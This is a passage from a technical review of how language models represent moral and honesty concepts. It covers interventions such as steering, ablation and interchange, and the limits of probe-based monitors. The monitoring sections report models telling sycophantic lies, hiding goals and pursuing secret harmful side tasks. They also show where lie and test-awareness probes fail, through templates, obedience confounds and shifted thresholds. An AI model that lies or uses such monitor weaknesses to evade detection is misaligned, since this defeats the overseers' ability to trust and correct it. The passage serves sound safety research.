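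The monkey recordings by Bernardi and colleagues include cases of high decoding with CCGP at chance and cases of high CCGP with high SD. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a CCGP below chance. A decoder was trained on hippocampal activity to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing, but 0.32 on the position of the prey the person had not chosen, which suggests that the left-right coding direction was reversed for the unchosen prey.

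A failure to decode a variable also needs careful interpretation. In the second monkey studied by Fascianelli and colleagues, the researchers could not linearly decode the cue's shape from all eight conditions together, but they could once they reduced the noise and looked at each rule separately. Step 2 of the protocol would catch such a case because it decodes each variable within every combination of the others.

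### No study of moral concepts has yet combined these tests

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply both CCGP and SD to moral variables in a language model. Neuroscientists do combine the measures. *The shape of our thoughts*, an article about research on abstract reasoning, names SD, CCGP and PS as the three metrics used. Zeng and Wang decoded all 35 dichotomies in language models, but they did so for a game's context rather than moral variables, and they don't report the average that would give SD.

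Each of the studies of moral concepts covers only part of the protocol. Cho and colleagues test cross-decoding, Yu and colleagues and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measure overlap, and Shi uses the crossed design. We therefore have evidence that some value directions overlap, but hardly any on whether a model represents wrongness the same way in fiction as in fact, or whether that representation changes when the speaker approves of the wrong act.

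## Testing by intervention whether one concept can be changed alone

Probe accuracy, angles, CCGP and SD only describe how activations are arranged. To test for causal coupling, a researcher has to change one concept inside the model and measure how the others change, if at all.

### Why geometry is not enough

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. In the overlapping case, a moral probe that ignores grammar has weights along a − 0.6b. If later layers separate the two values correctly, adding this vector to an activation raises the sentence's moral value by 1 but lowers its grammatical value by 0.6, while adding a changes only the moral value. If later layers instead measure positions along a and b, adding a − 0.6b changes only the moral value, while adding a changes both. We therefore can't tell from the arrangement of the activations which direction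 will change the moral value alone.

Later layers can also make the effect of a fixed change depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a given feature always moves the activation along the same line at that layer. Yet of 10,632 features selected for their role in recalling a city's country, only 25 changed the output in one consistent direction. Another 2,032 had effects that mostly stayed within a few dimensions. The criteria were strict and the study covers one layer of one model, but the results show that moving an activation along a fixed line need not change the output in a consistent way.

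### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let x be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The three main interventions replace x with x′:

- Steering: x′ = x + αv
- Ablation: x′ = x − (v·x)v
- Interchange: x′ = x + (v·x_source − v·x)v

Steering pushes the activation a chosen distance α along v. Ablation sets the activation's position along v to zero. Zero isn't always neutral, because the activations for ordinary sentences may all lie far to one side of it. Some researchers therefore move the activation to the average position instead.

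An interchange intervention takes the new position from another text, the source. Suppose the model is rating "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life", and the source is the ungrammatical sentence about selling counterfeit cancer medication. If v carries only moral value, the swap should lower the moral rating and leave the grammar rating high. The source differs in both values so that, if v also carries grammaticality, the grammar rating should fall too.

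Many concepts need more than one direction. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the general form as

x′ = P·x_source + (I − P)·x

where P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the usual argument for interchange, which is that it only uses values that the model actually produces. Steering can push an activation to places that no text reaches. The argument has a limit, though, because a natural value in the subspace and a natural value outside it may never occur together.

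### Controls

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so a steering experiment should compare the concept's vector with random vectors of the same length. Shi's study used two, which is too few. Even if the concept's direction were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect one time in three. With 19 random vectors, the chance falls to one in twenty.

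Random directions are often too weak a baseline for ablation and interchange, because activations hardly vary along most directions, so there is little to remove or swap. The same problem arises when a steering method can only change activations within a given subspace. Muratore and Mathis tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer multiple-choice questions as if the correct option were in a different position. They succeeded 94.8 percent of the time inside the subspace they had trained for this purpose and 34.2 percent inside a random one, but 83.9 percent inside a subspace of principal components, which had not been trained to represent position.

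Hoang and colleagues used better-matched controls. When they removed nine features that were active in a task of matching words to labels, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 percent. When they instead removed random sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6 percent across 20 sets.

The size of the change also needs a limit. Muratore and Mathis limit their edits to roughly the size of the largest changes that interchange interventions produce at the same place in the model. This is a sensible rule for steering in general.

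Two further checks can reveal side effects of the intervention. One is to measure concepts unrelated to value, as Cho and colleagues did with animal size when they ablated the moral direction. The other is to measure general ability, for instance by the model's perplexity on ordinary text. In a rating task, it also helps to add up the probabilities of all valid ratings. If that total drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the model has partly stopped doing the task, and a change in its average rating means little.

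### The selectivity matrix

A selectivity matrix collects these measurements. Each row is a concept that the researcher intervenes on, and each column is a concept that the researcher measures. In the following example, all numbers are invented. They give the change in a model's ratings, in standard deviations, when the researcher moves each concept from its average low value to its average high value:

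| Intervention on | Moral value | Grammar | Pleasantness | Animal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral value | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Grammar | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pleasantness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Random direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each concept could be changed alone, only the diagonal entries, from 2.0 to 1.8, would differ from the random row. Here, intervening on grammar has little effect on the other ratings, but intervening on moral value also changes the ratings for grammar and pleasantness. The matrix needn't be symmetric. The moral value intervention changes the grammar ratings by 0.8, while the grammar intervention changes the moral ratings by only 0.1.

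Mueller and colleagues, in their study of voice, tense, sentiment and domain, summarize such a matrix with two scores. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the other effects in its row. For moral value it is 2.0 / (0.8 + 1.2) = 1.0, and for grammar it is 1.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 7.5. (Animal size is a control, so it doesn't count.) Independence divides by the other effects in the column instead, so it measures how well a concept is protected from interventions on the others. For grammar it is only 1.5 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 1.4. Changing moral value or pleasantness therefore disturbs grammar, even though changing grammar barely affects either of them.

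### Sparse autoencoders and correlational scores

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that look separate in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B can also be changed separately. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and topic). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

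They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations. The basic kind computes

- features: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W₂f + b₂, up to a detail in how the constants enter

and learns its weights by minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one sentence. A Top-K autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest features. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activations. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe for each value of each concept.

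They first scored the features by correlation, without intervening. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) finds the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages these correlations. A second set of scores, called DCI-ES, comes from training classifiers to predict the concepts from the features:

- Disentanglement is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.
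- Completeness is 1 if a single feature predicts a concept, and 0 if all features contribute equally.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the features together predict the concept.
- Explicitness measures whether a simple classifier is enough to do so.

The autoencoders scored high on every measure except completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally improved little beyond about 10 features, but with the basic autoencoder they were still improving at 50.

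The researchers also made science and positive sentiment occur together more often in the training data. Probes had the highest MCC at most levels of correlation. The probes' scores and those of SpADE, an autoencoder, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The shift autoencoder's scores started lower than the probes' but held steady even at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts.

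Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best method, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. That seems too optimistic for probes, since Klein's probes picked up much of the wrong concept from restaurant reviews in which the correlation was 0.8. The MCC also understates the damage to the two correlated concepts, because it averages in voice and tense, which the manipulation left alone.

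### Features that are separate but not selective

For each concept value, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Probes on the last layer measured the effect on all 11 concept values. The table gives the average scores:

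| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Basic (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

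The best single concepts did better than these averages, with selectivity up to 1.29. More correlation in the training data didn't consistently worsen the scores, so correlated data can't be the main cause.

These scores make the individual side effects look larger than they were, because each score sums the side effects over seven to nine other concept values. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect was about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means that it was about 15 percent as large. Voice and tense also have two values each, so a single shift from active to passive can count as two side effects. Even so, side effects half as large as the intended effect are much larger than the disentanglement scores would suggest.

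The two kinds of score probably don't match because they concern different parts of the autoencoder. Disentanglement depends on W₁, which determines what activates a feature. Steering adds a column of W₂, and its effect depends on what later layers do with that vector. The researchers considered a related explanation, that the features that detect a concept are not the ones that control it, so they repeated the experiment with the features that had the strongest estimated influence on the last-layer probes. The effects became larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

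Selectivity is different from what the paper calls disjointness. Two features are disjoint if steering both at once has the sum of their separate effects:

effect(i and j) = effect(i) + effect(j)

The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. This is expected for the shift autoencoder because it works on the last layer, which is also the layer the probes use, and adding two vectors to an activation always changes a linear probe's score by the sum of their separate effects. The other autoencoders work on a middle layer, so their results show that later layers combine the changes almost additively.

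In the invented matrix, disjointness means that raising moral value and grammar together would raise the grammar ratings by 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. Disjointness doesn't remove the unwanted 0.8, but it makes it predictable, so an experimenter can cancel it. Adding −0.53 times the grammar intervention to the moral one brings the change in the grammar ratings to zero and still raises the moral ratings by 1.95.

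The study has some limits as evidence about value concepts. It includes only one evaluative concept, sentiment. The researchers steered autoencoder features, whereas most studies of moral concepts use directions from probes or differences of means. They also measured the steering scores using a push far outside the normal range, and they did not steer a random feature for comparison.

### RAVEL and the attributes of a city

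The earlier benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange interventions to test whether attributes can be separated. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For a city, these are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method claims to have found the subspace for continent in Llama2-7B. The researchers swap in that part of the activation for Tokyo while the model reads about Paris. The prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score is the average of the two:

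| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns a subspace by trying swaps and adjusting the subspace until the swaps change the target attribute as intended. MDAS also penalizes changes to the other attributes. It scored highest, but its lead is smaller than it looks. On prompts that the model answers correctly, an intervention that did nothing would score 100 on Iso and near zero on Cause, averaging about 50. The autoencoder scored slightly below that average.

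The attributes were also easier to separate at a later layer. When MDAS isolated a city's country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

Several later projects build on RAVEL. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into a standard score for sparse autoencoders, and *HyperDAS* (2025) trained a second network to choose which token to intervene on. *MIB* includes RAVEL among its tasks. Across MIB's tests of this kind, DAS again did best, and autoencoder features were no better than single neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, and chose layer 14 as the best place to intervene.

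DAS requires a known right answer after every swap. Muratore and Mathis removed this requirement by using the model's own answers as targets. Their method roughly matched DAS on several tasks but did worse on RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers.

They also found that a successful intervention may not carry over to new conditions, just as a probe may not. They used questions with lettered options to train subspaces for the position of the correct option. When the question receiving the swap had numbered options, the model's answer followed the source only 45 to 49 percent of the time, although the model answered 95 percent of such questions correctly. The model seems to find its answer partly in a different way when the options are numbered. An intervention on moral value should therefore also be tested in conditions that were not used to find the direction.

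### Crude interventions and real links

If changing one concept also changes another, that doesn't prove the two are entangled in the model. The intervention may have been too large or included part of the other concept. The concepts may also be linked for good reason. If a model were changed to place Paris in Japan, it would be reasonable for its answer about the language spoken there to change to Japanese.

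Trying a more precise method is one way to tell these apart. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent subspace that DAS had found, the time zone also changed 62 percent of the time. This side effect mostly disappeared with MDAS, so it came from the choice of subspace. But country and language remained tied together under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude.

The persistent pairs probably have different explanations. A country largely determines its language, but knowing a city's latitude barely helps predict its longitude. The model may recall both coordinates from the city's identity, or the methods may be unable to separate them because the answers are the same kind of number. All five methods looked for the attributes at the same token, so intervening elsewhere in the model might work better.

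Side effects can also arise because the space has too few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where their directions can't all be perpendicular. However they are arranged, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value, so a push along one direction moves the position along the other by at least half as much. This side effect doesn't indicate a flaw in the intervention or a meaningful link between the concepts.

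Reversing the push can also help distinguish a real link from general damage. The effect of a real link should reverse too, whereas general damage lowers performance either way. Suppose a push towards "morally good" raises grammar ratings by 0.2 and an equal push towards "morally bad" lowers them by 1.0. Half the difference between these changes, 0.6, is the part that reverses, and half their sum, −0.4, is the part that doesn't. If damage causes the second part, smaller pushes should shrink it faster than the first. If they don't, damage becomes a less plausible explanation.

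The side effect of overlap at the intervention layer also reverses when the push is reversed, so overlap needs its own test. The researcher can remove the grammatical component from the moral direction and steer again. If later layers measure position along b, this removes the side effect of the overlap, and any side effect that remains must arise in later layers. If the side effect grows, later layers were already correcting for the overlap, as in the first example of this section.

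The best evidence that a link between concepts operates in ordinary use comes from changing the text instead of the activations, as Cho and colleagues did with their crossed sentences. Their ablation results are also hard to explain as damage to the model, because a crude intervention would be unlikely to make grammar ratings more accurate.

Measuring only the target concept can hide all of these problems. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a test in which a concept became increasingly dependent on the rest of the data. A classifier that checked only whether the concept had changed gave a perfect score throughout. But when the researchers compared each result with the correct one, in which everything else stayed the same, the error rose gradually from 0.011 to 0.206.

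The correct matrix for value concepts may not be diagonal, because changing one concept should sometimes change another. If an intervention makes a model represent a harm as intended rather than accidental, the model should also judge the act more wrong, so a zero in that cell would be a fault. Its grammar ratings should not change. A researcher should therefore write down which cells ought to change, and in which direction, before running the intervention.

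## What the results imply for monitoring

A monitor is a detector that runs alongside a model in use and flags outputs for review. If the detector is a probe, its developers train it on situations for which they have labels, typically lies they instructed the model to tell, and then rely on it in situations for which they have none. Its accuracy on new examples of the training situations is weak evidence of its accuracy in the unlabeled ones. The relevant measure is cross-condition generalization, where each situation is a condition.

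Honesty is the best normative concept for testing this argument, because researchers have trained probes for it on many different datasets. Some datasets label statements by whether they are true, and others by whether the model believes them. The two labels differ when the model is mistaken, and both are hard to apply when the model is role-playing.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

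Ying and colleagues tested how well probes in Llama-3.3-70B transfer among what they call definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each, and half of the statements are false, such as "Peter Pan cannot fly". The ethical set has 4,000 short cases from ETHICS in which the user describes an act and the assistant says that it is or isn't wrong. The probe therefore apparently detects whether a moral verdict is correct, not whether the act is wrong.

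They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's own answers to science questions, then asked again while posing as an expert who favours a particular answer. The model lies if it drops its own answer for the expert's. In the honest examples, the expert favours the model's own answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. For the expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

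| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

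The reversed labels under the dishonest persona make the 0.28 less surprising, since a probe that learned to label literally true statements as lies would rank ordinary statements backwards. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying for monitoring. Ying and colleagues got nearly the same result when they kept only questions the model had initially answered correctly, so that every lie was also a false answer.

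### Why failed transfer does not rule out a common direction

Ying and colleagues reject some earlier researchers' view that failures like these are evidence that models have several unrelated notions of truth. The unabstract case shows why they are right. In that case, a moral probe trained only on grammatical sentences fails on ungrammatical ones, but a probe trained on both kinds finds the direction a, which works for both. Training on a single domain doesn't favor a, because the interaction c is just as useful within that domain.

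However, joint training can succeed even when the domains share no honesty direction. Suppose a model codes honesty in each of ten domains along a separate direction of length 3, perpendicular to the others. With noise of 0.5, a probe that sums the ten directions has an AUROC of 0.996 in every domain, but it would perform at chance in an eleventh domain with its own perpendicular direction. A joint probe must therefore be tested on a domain left out of its training.

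*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by models. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, or 0.915 without the hardest dataset. Joint training thus found something that carried over to new kinds of lie, which a sum of unrelated directions would not do.

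Using more varied questions doesn't always help. The same study also built honesty directions from role-play, using ten families of questions. The direction built from all the questions had a mean AUROC of 0.881 on the benchmark, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. Many of the added questions led honest characters to admit they didn't know something, which hurt detection of lies about knowledge.

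### Erasing truth one domain at a time

In one experiment to find which directions the domains share, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five probes were each accurate across the domains, and their directions were all perpendicular to one another. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. So even the part of the representation that the domains share takes up several dimensions.

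The researchers then deleted these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but near chance elsewhere. It isn't clear that they detect truth, because another language model wrote most of the statements, one domain at a time, and may have made claims false in different ways in different domains. This hardly matters for monitoring, since in either case a probe trained in one domain can come to rely on a direction that works only there.

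The second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes activations so that no linear probe can read a chosen concept. The researchers erased one kind of truth, retrained the probes for the other kinds, and tested them on every kind. Each retrained probe was still perfect on the kind it was trained on. The probes were at chance on the erased kind, as intended, but they also stopped working on some of the other kinds. Which transfers broke depended on both the erased kind and the kind used for training. Different groups of kinds therefore share different directions, and Ying and colleagues describe truth as coded on a spectrum from general to specific.

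### Changes after post-training

A monitor can also stop working because the model changes. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with stronger regularization of the probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation of sycophantic lying from other kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although a comparison of geometry can't show that. The results still give developers a reason to repeat the transfer tests after each round of training, since accuracy on plain facts could stay high while transfer to sycophancy falls.

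A direction that works for detection may be of little use for control. On factual questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, steering along domain-specific truth directions raised the log probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds by 5 to 7 percent, and a test made up of factual questions favours factual directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that a direction's usefulness for detection can differ from its usefulness for control. A general direction can still be used for monitoring, which only requires reading the model's activations. But if the direction doesn't affect the model's behaviour, it may only be correlated with lying, and that correlation can disappear when circumstances change.

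### Layers, tasks and instructions

Transfer also depends on which layer the probe reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0. Only the probes from the middle layers ranked these correctly. Vicidomini's truth direction also ranked negated sentences backwards.

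Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to surface features such as whether a sentence is negated. The early probes probably detect whether the city and the country belong together, since detecting negation alone wouldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones. Such a probe would classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false, even though it is true, because the city and country don't match. Whatever the explanation, anyone who chose the layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could have picked layer 4 and built a monitor that misclassifies every negated statement.

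Harder tasks limited transfer even at a late layer. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities, while one trained on the five-city task scored 0.82. The prompt mattered too, since putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Developers should therefore train a monitor under the same instructions it will be used with, or test it under both sets of instructions.

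### Perfect transfer from a shared template

High transfer scores can also mislead. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But every lie, whatever the subject, came from the same role-play prompt, which begins by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the fiction game would score 1.000 in all six tests without representing honesty.

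Nyoma points out this problem and also tested transfer to a second format, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. AUROC fell to an average of 0.873 within a model and to 0.821 when the probe was also tested on a different model. These figures are the relevant ones for monitoring, and both are well above chance. But the model is told to deceive in both formats, so neither shows how well the probe would detect a lie that nobody requested.

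Other results also suggest that the probes detected features of the prompt. The geography probe scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer tested, although Poulis and colleagues found that early layers don't yet represent truth in a form that survives negation. When the honest prompts were padded with filler to match the length of the others, transfer between two of the models remained intact, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Transfer from English to four other languages stayed at 1.000 with matched lengths, but a fiction game differs from a plain question in more than length.

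### Truth, obedience and the wording of a denial

Many lie probes seem to detect whether the model is following instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared correct replies that broke an instruction with false replies that followed it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. On Llama-3.3-70B, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4, and that one tended to rank answers backwards on other tests. The study also had models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. One probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the true and false replies shared the same character prompt.

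The study's own probe scored 0.976 on that test. Its training data included prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly, to break the correlation between truth and obedience. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove this confound. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other confounds but only 0.171 on the characters, so there must be confounds that nobody has identified.

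These results suggest that Ying and colleagues' general direction may represent obedience. Their joint probe had to classify true statements as honest after a request for a fact, and false statements as honest after an instruction to play a dishonest person. Literal truth alone can't explain both classifications, but obedience could. The two studies also label falsehoods told in character in opposite ways. The stress test counts them as lies, because it compares them with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, while the expectation-inverted set counts them as honest. No monitor can satisfy both definitions, so developers have to choose one before they collect training data.

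Al Zami and colleagues found that wording can cause monitoring errors too. In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The researchers computed a direction by taking a model's average activations while it played characters who falsely deny knowledge and subtracting its average while it played honest characters. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, this direction flagged 88 percent of the lies, but also 95 percent of the honest denials. Balanced accuracy was still 0.91 because few of the honest answers in the dataset are denials.

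They then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", some of which were lies and some true. On Llama, their three main role-play directions scored at most 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. Another direction, found by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial, scored 0.793. It also beat the random range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. This is some evidence that a probe can detect whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics.

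### From test-like prompts to ordinary ones

Developers usually check monitors on benchmarks and then apply them to conversations, so the format almost certainly changes. Devbunova's probe for whether a model is being tested classified nearly all reformatted chat requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. It misclassified at least 94 percent of the reformatted requests at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so using a different layer would not have helped.

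Training on both formats corrected these errors, but only for the kinds of prompt in the training data. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two collections used to test whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This is understandable, because the prompts look much like requests from real users. But the second probe failed on this third kind of test even though it was trained on every combination of context and format. An honesty monitor could fail in the same way even if it were trained on every format its developers thought of.

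### Ranking lies and flagging them

AUROC can make a monitor look more useful than it is, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a monitor has to use a particular one. At layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, one of Al Zami and colleagues' probes ranked lies about hazardous knowledge with an AUROC of 0.936. At the threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies.

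The threshold had probably shifted, as in the overlapping case, but resetting it would solve only part of the problem. If the scores of lies and honest answers are Gaussian with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.936 catches about 43 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. To catch 90 percent at the same false-positive rate, it would need an AUROC of 0.995. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies on average.

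### One probe, several probes or joint training

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for a separate probe for each kind of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing simple facts with an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and varied the kind of dishonesty the prompt described, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Over ten datasets, probes trained with the standard prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and those trained with the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

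The last figure is too optimistic, since the researchers picked each winner on the data used to score it. When they picked the winner using half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so the differences are partly real. In a fairer test, they generated new data for 16 kinds of deception and applied the probe meant for each. That probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. The researchers didn't train one probe on all the kinds together, so the study shows that no single prompt is enough but not whether a common direction exists.

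In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the case for joint training. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Half are honest, and in the other half the assistant says something false, typically by contradicting what the conversation has already established. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had secretly been given a harmful side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best language models that read only the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). More training data kept improving the results, but that experiment always drew equally on all 28 families, so it did not test whether adding more kinds of lie helps.

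The probes also worked on lies that nobody could identify from the text. Eight models had hidden goals and denied them, and the probes distinguished these false denials from true ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight. But the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether they had answered truthfully worked about as well (a median of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes), so a developer might not need a probe for this purpose.

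Hollinsworth and colleagues correct for shifted scores by asking a question after each of the agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply and subtract one probe score from the other, which cancels anything the context adds to both. This re-centres the scores without assuming that lies and honest answers are equally common. However, they still set the final threshold on the test data, and they used a more specific question for the longer tasks to avoid false alarms. The study therefore doesn't show that one threshold would work everywhere. Even at the 1 percent rate they aimed for, an honest agent would cause an average of one false alarm every hundred steps.

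The choice among these designs depends on which transfer tests a concept passes:

| Result of the transfer tests | Suitable monitor | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and accuracy stay high in new domains | One probe, one threshold | A confound that all the domains share, such as a template |
| AUROC stays high, accuracy drops | One probe, with the threshold reset or the scores re-centred in each domain | Too few honest examples to set a strict threshold |
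| Single-domain probes fail, but a joint probe works on domains left out of its training | Joint training, with thresholds reset | A new kind of lie unlike any in the training data |
| A joint probe works only on its training domains | One probe per domain | Lies in a domain that has no probe |

On current evidence, honesty mostly belongs in the third row. Joint training transfers better than training on one dataset, but the thresholds are unreliable and some kinds of lie go undetected. Separate probes are a sensible addition where developers know which kind of lie concerns them most, but each probe adds false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1 percent of honest answers and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15 percent of honest answers. To keep the total at 1 percent, each probe could flag only about 1 honest answer in 1,600, and each would then miss more lies. The errors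 of real probes are correlated, which reduces this problem. Natarajan and colleagues found that six of their 16 deception probes gave nearly the same scores, so a developer could probably drop most of those six with little loss in detection.

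## What the results imply for steering and training

Steering and training change a model's values, whereas a monitor only reads them. If the values are factorized, developers could correct a model's honesty without disturbing its fairness, but bad training could also destroy its honesty while leaving its other values intact. If the values are entangled, good training in one area could improve the model's values in others, but bad training could also worsen them.

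In a simple linear model, the angle between two value directions determines how much both good and bad training on one value affect the other, so no angle lets only the good effects spread. For example, if later layers read honesty and harmlessness along directions with a cosine of 0.6, training that moves the activations one unit towards honesty also raises harmlessness by 0.6, and training that moves them one unit away from honesty lowers harmlessness by the same amount.

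Overlap between value directions also makes damage easier to notice. If the directions for honesty and harmlessness have a cosine of 0.6, a loss of honesty shows up in a test of harmlessness. If the directions are perpendicular, developers need a separate test for every value they care about, because a loss of one doesn't show up in tests of the others.

A developer can still correct one value without changing another when the two overlap. Cho and colleagues improved grammar ratings by reversing the moral direction, but this made moral ratings worse, and they warn that suppressing morality is not an ideal remedy. A developer who knows both directions can instead push along the part of one that is perpendicular to the other. To have the same effect on the intended value, this push must be 1/sin θ times as long as an ordinary one, where θ is the angle between the directions. That is 1.25 times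 as long when cos θ is 0.6, and 3.2 times as long when it is 0.95. Longer pushes are more likely to damage the model, so selective steering gets gradually harder as overlap grows.

### Spread across topics and across values

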